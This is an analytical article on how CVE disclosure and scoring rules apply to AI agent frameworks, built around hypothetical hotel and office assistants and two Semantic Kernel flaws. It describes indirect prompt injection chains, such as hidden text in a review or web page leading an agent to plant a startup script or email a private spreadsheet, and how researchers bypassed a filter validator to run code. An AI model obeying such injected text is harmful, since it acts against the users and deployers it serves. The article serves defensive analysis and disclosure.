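# CVE records for AI agent frameworks: deciding, disclosing and scoring flaws when the model chooses the action

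## How a model's output becomes an action, and how software flaws get a CVE number

An agent framework is a software library that connects a large language model to tools and carries out the tool calls the model generates. A tool is an ordinary function that might search a database, fetch a web page, write a file or start a process. Well-known frameworks include Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed security flaw a shared identifier, such as CVE-2026-26030. In an agent framework, text from an attacker can lead the model to generate a harmful call, which the framework then carries out. Suppliers, researchers and the organisations that assign CVE identifiers disagree about when this reveals a flaw in a product, and about whose product has the flaw.

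### One tool call from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, a developer gives a hotel-finding assistant three tools. `search_hotels` takes a city and a maximum price and queries a database. `read_page` takes a web address and returns the page's text. `save_itinerary` takes a file name and some text and writes a file on the server. A user asks the assistant to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon under 150 euros and save the details.

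The framework first tells the model which tools are available by sending each function's name, description, and parameters with their types. These definitions are written in JSON, a text format for structured data. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, they go into the system message (the instructions that come before the conversation) and count as input like any other text. The model therefore receives the tool descriptions, the developer's instructions and the user's request together.

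The model then generates a reply, which can be prose or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and the arguments to run it with. Here it would name `search_hotels`, with "Lisbon" as the city and 150 as the maximum price. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model, and states that "The model never runs anything on its own".

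Next the framework reads the function name and arguments from the reply and runs the function, turning generated text into an action. Security engineers use the word "sink" for the code where an argument takes effect, such as the line that queries the database or writes the file.

The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces either an answer for the user or another tool call. For the Lisbon request, the model might call `read_page` in the second round to fetch a hotel's website, and `save_itinerary` in the third. Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* explains that Semantic Kernel repeats this cycle until the model returns an ordinary message or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

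A developer could write this loop by hand. Microsoft lists the steps: describe the functions, send the history, parse the reply, invoke the right function with the right arguments, and return the result. A framework handles these steps, along with some security decisions. Semantic Kernel exposes to the model only the functions a programmer has marked, so helper functions can stay out of its reach. Programmers can also keep sensitive values from the model. In Microsoft's example of a pizza-ordering plugin, the model can choose the size and toppings, but the application supplies the cart and payment IDs.

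Another decision is whether function calls need approval before they run. Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes* says that Semantic Kernel defaults to automatic invocation, in which the framework runs whichever functions the model has chosen without any action from the calling program. A developer who wants to check the calls first has to switch to manual mode, in which the framework passes the list of chosen functions to the developer's code, which decides which ones to run.

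### Where a stranger's text gets in

Each round of the loop adds text to the model's input, and much of it comes from people the developer doesn't know. Some comes from the user's message, and some from retrieved documents. Many applications look up relevant passages in a document store and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The hotel assistant might retrieve travellers' reviews this way. Tool results also contain outside text. `read_page` returns whatever a website's owner has put on the page, and `search_hotels` returns hoteliers' descriptions of their own hotels.

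Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a document, web page or other source for a system to read. For example, a review of a Lisbon hotel could praise the breakfast and then instruct any AI assistant reading it to save specific text under a specific file name. A user who asked the assistant to find a room might never see the review.

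*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, was published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. It gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in his application telling the model to approve him for interview. David C thinks it is dangerous to compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Web developers tend to make that comparison, but SQL injection has a proper cure. With parameterised queries, a program passes the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret that text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers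 can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions or by marking untrusted passages as data, but David C expects that these measures may never stop attacks entirely.

The harm an injection can do depends on the tools connected to the model. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all of them. A malicious review might lead to a bad recommendation if the hotel assistant could only search, but with `save_itinerary` connected, it might cause the assistant to put a file on the company's server.

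Where the agent runs matters too, especially for direct injection. A user who tricks an assistant on their own laptop into writing a file gains little, since they could have written the file themselves. If the assistant runs on a travel company's server, the same trick lets a member of the public with only chat access write to the server's disk.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection more broadly, as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, according to SC Media. This includes a user persuading a chatbot to break its own safety rules, even if the user gains no access to anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications, although recorded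 incidents are still fairly few. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns and is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed.

### Who could have prevented it

If the review does lead to a harmful file on the server, there are four parties who might have prevented it.

| Party | In the hotel assistant | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | How readily the model follows instructions that turn up in reviews and web pages |
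| Framework supplier | The company or project that maintains the library | Which functions the model can see, how the library handles their arguments, whether calls wait for approval |
| Tool author | The programmer who wrote `save_itinerary` | What the function does with a file name and which folders it accepts |
| Deployer | The travel company that built the assistant and runs it | Which tools to connect, what permissions the program has, whose text it reads |

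In practice, one organisation often fills several of these roles. Framework suppliers ship ready-made tools with their libraries, and deployers also write their own. Anthropic reports that deployer-written tools account for the vast majority of tool use with its models. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes the tool's description and the deployer's application carries out the operation. Anthropic runs the code for web search on its own servers, which makes it both the model developer and the tool's operator.

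Microsoft's security researchers found two serious flaws in Semantic Kernel. They wrote that a model that turns language into tool calls is behaving as designed, and that the vulnerability lies in how the framework and its tools trust its output. This position is hard to dismiss as an excuse, since it puts the fault in Microsoft's own framework. But it settles who is at fault only where the framework or tool should have checked something. David C also assumes that a model cannot enforce a boundary, but he concludes more broadly that whoever designs the whole system should use ordinary code to limit what it can do, and should consider not using a language model at all if the remaining risk is intolerable. For the hotel assistant, much of that responsibility would fall on the travel company.

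### The path of an ordinary flaw

The CVE system developed around flaws that didn't involve language models, and it is easiest to explain with a flaw of that kind. Suppose the travel company's website uses an open-source library to receive guests' holiday photos. The library saves each photo under whatever file name the sender supplies, without checking that the resulting path stays inside the photo folder. A stranger can therefore overwrite other files on the server by choosing a suitable file name.

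A researcher notices this and writes privately to the supplier, here the volunteers who maintain the library. They reproduce the problem, confirm that it is a flaw, repair the code and prepare a new version. Meanwhile, the researcher keeps quiet, and the two sides agree on a publication date. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure. On the agreed day, the supplier releases the new version with an advisory, a public notice that gives the affected versions, the harm an attacker could do and the repaired version. This process is more custom than law. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list notice to the supplier, a period of silence and an agreed date among the common elements of disclosure policies, but the programme does not require any particular policy.

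A CVE identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised by the CVE Program to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. The CNA whose scope fits best gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If no other suitable CNA assigns one, a CNA of last resort can. The CNA often reserves the identifier before publication so that the advisory can include it.

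The CNA also publishes the CVE record, within 72 hours of making the identifier public. The record must name at least one product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause, and link to a public source of information. The CNA would normally choose the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The flaw in the photo library would be labelled CWE-22 (path traversal), as thousands of other flaws are, but its CVE identifier would be unique.

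Analysts rate a flaw's severity with a separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether the attacker needs an account first, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The CNA may include a score in the CVE record, but the CNA rules do not require one. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes in CVE records and adds information to many of them, including severity scores and machine-readable product names. The CNA and the NVD may therefore publish different scores for the same flaw.

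The last step is a scanner, a program that compares the software installed on a company's machines with the products and versions in published records and raises an alert when it finds a match. The travel company sees the alert and installs the new version of the library. However, inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers lead to false alarms, as Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described at a public forum on 30 July (notes in CVE Program, 2026). Even a correct match may not mean that a machine is exposed. One of the Semantic Kernel flaws affected only agents that used a particular kind of search store in its default configuration, and a version number alone does not show whether an agent is set up that way.

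A CVE identifier for an agent flaw does not show that the flaw is serious, and several speakers at the forum warned against reading records that way. Jerry Gamblin, of the security company Empirical Security, said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that more records do not by themselves mean that vulnerabilities are getting out of hand. Ray Carney of Tenable, which sells scanners, said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but that an organisation needs other information, such as whether attackers are using it, to decide what to fix first. Without an identifier, though, a scanner that relies on CVE records has nothing to match, and the deployer may never hear that a fix exists.

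### One harmful file

Suppose the hotel assistant reads the malicious review. The model calls `save_itinerary` with a small script and a file name that leads to the folder of programs the server starts at login. The framework runs the call, and the script runs at the next login.

If the author of `save_itinerary` meant it to write only to a folder of itineraries but forgot to check the path, the flaw is the same as the one in the photo library, except that the input comes from a model instead of a web form. A few lines of code would fix it. But the travel company might instead have connected a general-purpose `write_file` tool, which is documented as writing wherever the program has permission. That tool worked as intended and isn't missing a check. In both cases, the model also followed an instruction in a stranger's hotel review, and a path check would not stop it from following another.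 The same script ends up in the same folder either way. Should this get a CVE record, and if so, which product should the record name?

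## What the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability

The hotel assistant's harmful file deserves a CVE record only if it reveals a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines that term in section 4.1 of its CNA Operational Rules. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026, and CNAs may not apply its changes to records they published before then.

The definition has two parts, joined by a semicolon. One part covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules don't specify whether a flaw has to fit both descriptions or whether they are two ways of describing the same thing. This makes no difference for the photo library in the previous section, because a missing path check fits both, but it can matter for an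 agent, because a product may fail to do what its users were promised even though no line of its code is wrong.

In an invented example, an office assistant can read web pages, open the user's files and send email. A user asks it to summarise a page about conference venues. The page's owner has hidden an instruction there for any AI assistant to send the user's salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The model calls the file tool and then the email tool, and the framework runs both calls. The spreadsheet goes to a stranger even though both tools work as described.

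### The definition applied to the leaked spreadsheet

The harm is the easiest part to establish, because someone without permission has read private information, which is a loss of confidentiality. If the page had made the assistant alter the spreadsheet, the harm would have been to integrity. If the assistant had deleted the spreadsheet, the harm would have been to availability as well. Under rule 4.1.2, conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. The rule's examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and some other violation of security policy.

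A page that only makes the summary rude or badly written would therefore not qualify. This was less settled two years ago. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August record a group of members asking whether poor output from an AI product is a vulnerability, and whether it is one when a company applies a product trained on medical conditions to business. Rule 4.1.2 settles most such cases, but some remain hard. For example, if a false summary leads the user to pay money into the wrong account, a CNA might reasonably call that a loss of integrity.

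The definition also requires that someone can exploit the weakness, but it sets no minimum success rate. If a model follows the hidden instruction in three runs out of twenty, those three runs still show that the attack is possible. Proving this to someone else may be harder. A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" before it assigns an identifier, and according to the 2024 notes, suppliers often update AI services at least daily. A researcher's demonstration may therefore stop working before the supplier tries it, even though nobody has fixed the weakness.

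The weakness itself must be in a product. In the office assistant, it could be the way the application mixes web text with instructions, the lack of an approval step before email goes out, or the default settings, since the rules cover settings as well as coding mistakes. NVIDIA considers the model's own susceptibility to hostile input to be outside the CVE definition. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so an agent that a company built only for its own staff would normally get no record, even if it leaked the same spreadsheet.

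The security policy, which usually concerns who may do what, is the most difficult part. The user was allowed to open the spreadsheet and send email, and the assistant acted with the user's permissions, so an ordinary permission check would have passed both calls. The owner of the web page was allowed to do neither. Whether this violated a policy depends on whether the supplier promised, or users could fairly assume, that text on a web page cannot direct the tools. An implicit policy is unwritten, and the rules list this question among those that need a CNA's judgment.

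Under Rule 4.1.4, a CNA should not normally treat a physical attack as a vulnerability, but it should if the product has a specific feature, claim or policy that defends against the attack. For example, if a device deletes its data after several failed logins, a way around that defence counts as a vulnerability. The rules contain no equivalent for actions chosen by a model. A CNA could still reason in the same way and treat a supplier's promise to keep web pages away from the tools as a security boundary that the hostile page crossed.

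### Weaknesses, techniques and incidents

A CVE record identifies a vulnerability, which is one or more weaknesses as they occur in a particular product. People use "prompt injection" to mean a kind of mistake, a method of attack or an incident that harmed someone, and a CVE record identifies none of these.

A weakness is a general kind of mistake. CWE-1427 is the catalogue entry closest to prompt injection. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes it as covering products that build prompts in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. The entry lists no supplier or version.

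CVE-2024-3303 is a vulnerability of that kind in GitLab EE, an edition of the GitLab platform for storing and managing code. According to the record, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker that only certain people may read. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, one for each of three release lines.

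A technique is what the attacker does, and it may work against many products. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, describes MITRE ATLAS as a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. An ATLAS entry can help a defender plan, but a scanner can't match it to an installed version of a product.

An incident is an actual event, such as the salary spreadsheet arriving in a stranger's inbox. A vulnerability can exist without an incident. For example, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists the state of exploitation as "none" in its assessment in the GitLab record. An incident can also happen without a vulnerability in any product, for instance when an attacker steals a password or an administrator knowingly turns off a protection.

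In both the GitLab case and the office assistant's leak, private text reached an attacker through a model. The GitLab case shows that a CNA can fit such a leak into the CVE system. But GitLab had marked the issue as private, which set a clear boundary, while a user's own assistant may not have one between the web pages it reads and the email it sends.

### Rules that favour a record

In the rules, "must" is binding, "should" is a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules that matter for agents are recommendations, so two CNAs can both follow them and reach different conclusions about the same flaw.

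Under Rule 4.2.3, one of the few binding rules, a CNA must not use the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence, as the sole basis for its decision. The CVE Program introduced this principle in version 4.0 of the rules in 2024, explaining that "nothing is automatically out of bounds". A supplier therefore can't refuse a record for the office assistant simply because a language model chose to send the email. It can still refuse on other grounds, such as never having promised to protect files from web pages. The nature of the model can also be part of its argument, as long as it isn't the only reason.

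Under Rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign identifiers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as David C warned, but that is no reason to withhold a record if the office assistant has a vulnerability. However, the rule applies only after somebody has decided that a vulnerability exists, so it can't be used to establish that an unfixable property of language models is one.

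Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. Microsoft's description of the two Semantic Kernel flaws as vulnerabilities in its own framework is this kind of finding. The rules contain no similar recommendation to accept a supplier's finding that its product has no vulnerability, although a supplier that is also a CNA usually gets to decide first.

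Under Rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of them, when technology or attitudes change. One example is a cryptographic algorithm that was secure until computers became fast enough to break it. Another is sending data without encryption, which people once accepted and now often don't. Similarly, if it became normal practice for agents to get approval before sending email, a CNA could treat the lack of an approval step as a vulnerability, even in a product whose code had not changed. The rule permits this but doesn't require it, and it gives no test for when attitudes have changed enough.

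Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort in good faith and still cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Some records exist because a CNA was unsure, so a record is not always proof of a definite defect.

### Insecure defaults and imperfect defences

Many agent cases depend on a default setting, because it often determines whether anyone sees a tool call before it runs. Under Rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, and the rule includes a warning that such findings may attract more disputes than others. The question had been on the CVE Board's list for some time, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January still list a vote on allowing CNAs to assign identifiers for insecure defaults among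 the topics for future meetings. Version 4.2.0 then added more detailed guidance.

Under that guidance, CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if it enables direct exploitation. But they may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. The rules don't specify which provision prevails when a default is both well documented and directly exploitable. The wording slightly favours a record, since "should" is stronger than "may". A supplier could reply that a hostile page doesn't exploit the default directly, because the attack also needs the user to open the page and the model to follow its instructions.

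Semantic Kernel's automatic function invocation is a real default of this kind. Microsoft documents it, which helps its case, but the rule also requires the setting to be widely known. Developers might know about it when the people using their applications don't, and the rules don't specify whose knowledge counts. They do recommend that CNAs consider "common use cases" as well as the documentation, which suggests that a warning that few people read may not be enough.

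Under Rule 4.1.6, the ability to get around an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Such techniques include filters that look for injected instructions and training a model to give priority to the real instructions. If an attacker rewords the hidden text until the office assistant's filter misses it, the supplier learns nothing new. The rule makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in how a supplier implemented it. A programming error that stopped the filter from examining any web pages would probably fall under the second exception.

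The rule covers the bypass but not what the attacker reaches afterwards. In ordinary software, a mistake in handling memory is still a vulnerability even if an attacker has to defeat a protective measure before using it. For an agent, the CNA has to ask whether there is a flaw behind the filter. If the email tool was supposed to refuse outside addresses and failed to, that is a flaw regardless of the filter. If the filter was the spreadsheet's only protection from the web page, the supplier can cite the rules to argue that the attacker merely beat an imperfect defence, and the researcher can cite them to argue that relying on such a defence for private files was the flaw.

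Under Rule 4.1.5, CNAs should not count a flood of network traffic as a vulnerability, but they may count a failure to implement common defences against it. This helps the researcher because a CNA might, by analogy, accept that no supplier can stop every injected instruction and still fault a supplier for leaving out an approval step that most of its competitors had.

### The same leak under different promises

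The versions below differ only in the documentation, the default and the supplier's promise. In each one, the model reads the same page and the same stranger receives the same spreadsheet. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules, and a CNA could defend a different verdict in several rows.

| Documentation | Setting when the leak happens | Promise | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of how email is approved | Default: sends without asking | None | Vulnerability, because the default is surprising and undocumented (4.1.3.2) |
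| Prominent, widely known warning | Default: sends without asking | None | Open: 4.1.3.4 permits a refusal, 4.1.3.3 favours a record |
| Clear warning against turning approval off | User has turned approval off | Approval while the setting is on | Not a vulnerability (4.1.3.5) |
| Approval described as mandatory | Default: asks, but a coding error skips the question | No outside email without approval | Vulnerability, because an explicit policy has failed |
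| Filter described as imperfect | Default: sends without asking | Filter will stop some attacks | Bypassing the filter does not count (4.1.6), but the default still might |

The version with the coding error is the clearest case of a vulnerability, because the supplier promised that no email would leave without approval and an error in its own code let email out anyway. The model hardly matters in that version. The version in which the user turned approval off is almost as clearly not a vulnerability, since CNAs should not blame a product for a well-documented change that an authorised user made to its settings. Most real arguments will concern the versions in between, where the product sends email without asking and the supplier has promised little or nothing.

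These versions also give suppliers an awkward incentive to promise less. A supplier that promises approval and fails to deliver it gets a record, while a competitor that promises nothing and prints a warning may avoid one, although its customers are no safer. The words "implicit security policy" limit this tactic, because users can have reasonable expectations that a supplier never put in writing. But documentation should still count. Participants at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum complained of AI-assisted reports that ignored a product's stated trust model. Jessy Ayala, of the University of California, Irvine, argued there that assessments should take account of each project's security policy and scope. This is fair to volunteer maintainers who have explained what their software does and doesn't protect, but a supplier could abuse it by declaring everything out of scope.

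A supplier's response can also settle whether there was a vulnerability. Suppose the supplier makes approval the default after the leak. If it made the change to address a vulnerability, CNAs should agree that there was one, under rule 4.1.3.6. If it describes the same change as a general improvement, the rule is much less helpful.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies that want to assign identifiers to flaws they discover, adds requirements to the ordinary rules. Participants must not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. Reading web pages and sending email are ordinary uses of an office assistant, so this rule would not exclude its leak. It might exclude a flaw in a laboratory agent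 whose supplier supports it only on a closed set of trusted documents. The pilot also suggests asking whether the real problem is that the supplier should not have exposed the function by default. For the office assistant, that question is more useful than asking whether the model should have ignored the page.

### One CNA's narrower test

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in Erlang and related languages, publishes its own criteria for assigning an identifier. The issue must exist in a released product, an attacker must be able to realistically trigger it, it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it must violate the intended security model. The office assistant's leak easily meets the first three criteria.

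The last condition is narrower than the CVE Program's definition. The foundation explains it as the violation of a security property that the system "is designed to enforce". A user's reasonable but mistaken belief that web pages can't trigger email might be evidence of an implicit policy under the CVE Program's rules, but it would not show that the designers had built anything to enforce that policy. The foundation would accept the coding error as a vulnerability. It could reject the version with no documentation and no promise, though the rule on surprising defaults favours treating that version as one. It would probably also reject the version with a prominent warning, because one item on its checklist is whether the issue affects users who follow documented practices.

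Another item on the checklist is whether a change in the affected product itself could fix the issue. The foundation uses this to help decide whether a vulnerability exists, while in the CVE Program the possibility of a separate fix mainly helps a CNA decide how many vulnerabilities there are. With agents, the answer depends on how the researcher describes the flaw, so two reports of the same leak could be judged differently because of wording alone. If the researcher writes "The assistant sends email without approval", the flaw can be fixed within the assistant, but "The model obeys text on web pages" may need work by the model's developer, and even then nobody may be able to fix it completely.

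Part of the difference may come from the definition that each organisation quotes. The foundation quotes a shorter one from the CVE Glossary, which refers to a weakness in "computational logic" and does not mention security policy. Version 4.2.0 of the rules attributes the longer definition to the same glossary. The foundation's condition about the intended security model partly makes up for the omission, but it covers only policies that the designers had in mind. The foundation's page has no equivalent of the advice to assign a CVE ID when in doubt, though as a CNA it must also follow the general rules.

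### The AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Program has been preparing more specific guidance for about two years. Its AI Working Group grew out of informal meetings in 2024, and by August 2024 it was collecting cases to help define "guardrails" for AI-related flaws. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on how CNAs should treat these flaws. The CVE Program planned to review the first draft of an AI playbook on 12 May 2025, but at the Board's meeting on 25 June it was still waiting for a first draft, which it expected by 7 July.

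The Board discussed a draft of the playbook on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the playbook was meant to clarify, for organisations that release products containing AI, when flaws in AI systems should get CVE identifiers. It concentrated on issues such as prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run code hidden inside it. The working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Participants also saw a need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

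The minutes do not include the draft's criteria for prompt injection. The emphasis on applications would point a CNA to the office assistant rather than the model behind it, but it doesn't establish whether sending email without approval is a vulnerability. Board members broadly supported a related proposal to add case studies to the CVE website, with practical examples of assignments. Several worked examples of agents under different defaults would probably be more useful to a CNA than another general definition.

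The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook by early October 2026. The notes of its July forum on AI-enabled discovery don't mention it. The rules that took effect in August mention artificial intelligence only in the clause about types of technology and don't mention prompt injection. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January report members' view that deciding what is a vulnerability can be "complex and ambiguous" where existing guidance doesn't clearly cover the case. For now, a CNA that receives a report about the office assistant has to work from the general rules. Rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider updating those rules if consensus develops around such "Vulnerability-like" issues.

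## Framework code that trusts what the model sends

The general rules are enough for some agent flaws because the framework's own code contains an ordinary mistake. The code passes a model-written argument to a sink without the checks that any untrusted input needs. The hotel assistant's `save_itinerary`, which lacks a path check, has this kind of flaw. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had two, CVE-2026-26030 and CVE-2026-25592. Their CVE records appeared in February 2026, and Microsoft's researchers published a full account of both on 7 May.

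When the model writes an argument, the framework can't detect whether its content came from the user or from a stranger's text that the model has read. Parameter types offer little protection, because a string can contain anything, including program code. Microsoft therefore tells developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as input from an attacker.

### A city name inside a line of Python

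The researchers demonstrated CVE-2026-26030 with a hotel-finding agent they built. They kept the hotels in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which finds the records closest in meaning to a query, and gave the model a `search_hotels` function that took a city. If a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the function with "Paris", and the framework filtered the hotels by city before searching them by meaning.

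Semantic Kernel narrowed each search with a one-line Python function generated for that search. It inserted the city into a piece of text, producing `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passed the text to `eval`, which runs text as code. Only the quotation marks separated the city from the code around it. Even an innocent search for hotels in L'Aquila should fail, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and leaves invalid Python. An attacker can exploit the same mistake with a value that closes the quotation marks and continues with valid code.

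The framework's developers had anticipated this danger. Before `eval` ran, a validator rejected any text that was not a one-line function or that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones. Semantic Kernel then ran the function with Python's built-in functions removed.

The researchers got past all of these defences. Their input was a valid one-line function, so it passed the structure check, and it used names that weren't on the list. It didn't need the built-in functions, because ordinary Python objects link to the rest of the language, and code can follow those links to something that starts a program. With a single prompt, the researchers made the agent open the calculator on its host machine, and an attacker could have started a more harmful program instead.

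The framework used `eval` to run text that a stranger could influence. That is a flaw however good the validator in front of it was, though a supplier might cite rule 4.1.6, on imperfect defences, to argue against a record. The validator also weakens any claim that the framework expected only trusted filters, because trusted filters would have needed little checking.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs some way to influence the agent's input, and the agent must use the framework's search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. MITRE's CVE record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), covers versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. Developers who can't upgrade should avoid using the store in production. Upgrading doesn't show whether somebody exploited the flaw earlier, so Microsoft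 also advises deployers to check the whole period when they ran a vulnerable version for unexpected programs or network connections started by the agent's process.

Accounts of the repair differ. In May, Microsoft described four layers of protection:

- The filter may contain only permitted kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic.
- It may call only permitted functions.
- It may not use attributes that lead from an object to the rest of Python.
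- The only bare name it may use is that of the record it is examining.

The project's advisory (GitHub, 2026) links to a narrower change that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo, a security company, examined that change and likewise described a new list of forbidden attributes. This matches only one of Microsoft's four layers, and the others may have come from separate changes. The difference matters because a list of permitted expressions rejects anything not on it, while a list of forbidden names fails once someone finds a dangerous name it omits, which is how the researchers got past the original validator.

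None of the four layers, as Microsoft describes them, stops a city name from closing its quotation marks. If the framework still inserts the name unescaped, a crafted name could no longer start a program, but it might still change which hotels the filter lets through. Comparing the city as a plain value, without building a line of code around it, would prevent both attacks.

### A file helper offered to the model by mistake

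CVE-2026-25592 was in the Semantic Kernel plugin `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox instead of on its own machine. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* explains that a Hyper-V boundary, which separates virtual machines, fully isolates each session. Microsoft designed the sessions for untrusted code, including code written by a language model. Hostile code is therefore allowed to run in a session, but it must not reach the machine where the agent runs.

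Files sometimes have to cross that boundary, so the plugin includes helper functions that run on the agent's machine and copy files in and out. In the .NET version, the download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, had a label that makes Semantic Kernel offer a function to the model. Because of this label, which Microsoft says was there by accident, the model received a description of the helper and could choose where on the agent's machine to save a file, and the helper accepted any path.

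An attacker could exploit this by injecting two instructions. The first was for the agent to write a malicious script inside the session, where it was still contained. The second was for the agent to download the script to the Windows Startup folder on its own machine, where it would run the next time someone signed in. The attacker did not need to break the Hyper-V isolation, because the framework had given the model a tool for moving files across it.

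The upload helper had a similar flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any local path, so an injected instruction could copy private files, such as keys for logging in to other servers, into the session.

The official record, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), covers versions of Semantic Kernel for .NET before 1.71.0. Lutra Security's early copy of the record (2026) shows that it originally listed 1.70.0 as the fixed version, so a deployer who promptly installed 1.70.0 would have had to upgrade again. GitHub's advisory of almost the same title (2026) also lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.3, probably because of the upload helper.

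The sources also differ on who was exposed. According to the advisory, only applications that use `SessionsPythonPlugin` were vulnerable, while according to Microsoft's May account, every agent on an older .NET version was. The advisory is more convincing because the faulty helpers belong to that plugin, but upgrading is safer for a deployer who isn't sure which plugins an application loads.

Microsoft repaired the download helper in two ways. It removed the label, so the model no longer sees the function and can't call it. For developers who call the helper from their own code, it added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Microsoft also added similar protection for uploads. According to Miggo, developers must now turn uploads on explicitly and name the folders they may use. Before upgrading, developers could protect themselves with a filter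 that checked the path in each call to either helper, which, like Microsoft's fixes, didn't change the model.

### Replacing the model with a web request

One way to test whether a defect depends on the model is to replace the model with an ordinary web request that carries the same argument. If the code is still unsafe, the defect would exist without the model. This substitution test is a thought experiment, not a CVE Program rule. It applies to agent frameworks a standard that web developers have long known, that they must not pass a visitor's input to `eval` or let it choose any path on a server.

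The answer is easy for the search filter. Suppose a hotel website passes whatever a visitor types in its city box to the same search code. A visitor could type the value that the researchers got the model to write, and the server would run it. No one could reasonably blame the website's developer for accepting a city name.

Microsoft described an attack without a model two months before its May account. Its security entry of 10 March, Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), describes an attacker who finds an application that lets users submit filter strings over the network and sends it a specially crafted one. The explanation doesn't mention prompts or agents. The March attacker supplies a whole filter, while the May attacker supplies only a city that goes into one, but both inputs reach the same evaluation code. A supplier might argue that the mistake lies with an application that accepts whole filters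 from strangers, but that argument doesn't work when the attacker supplies only a city.

The download helper is harder to judge. Its path argument would be just as dangerous if it came from a web request, but a web request couldn't reach the helper unless a developer had connected the two. Many well-regarded functions write to whatever path their caller supplies, including the basic file-writing function this helper used. If a developer put one of them behind a public web form with no checks, most people would blame the developer.

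In the real case, the framework made the connection, so a fair substitution has to replace that part as well. If a web library accidentally published an internal file-writing helper at a public address, letting anyone who could reach the server choose the path, that would plainly be a flaw in the library, even if the helper worked perfectly when its developers called it themselves. By this version of the test, CVE-2026-25592 doesn't depend on a model either. But the verdict now rests on two mistakes, offering the function and failing to check the path. A test that looked only at the argument would miss the first, which Microsoft treats as the root cause.

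A commentary by securityv0 gives more weight to that mistake, arguing that the defect in both Semantic Kernel flaws was that the framework gave the agent powerful tools the operator had never explicitly authorised. This fits the download helper well but is less convincing for the search filter, because the researchers had deliberately given their agent a search function. They could reasonably have expected it to search without running its argument as code.

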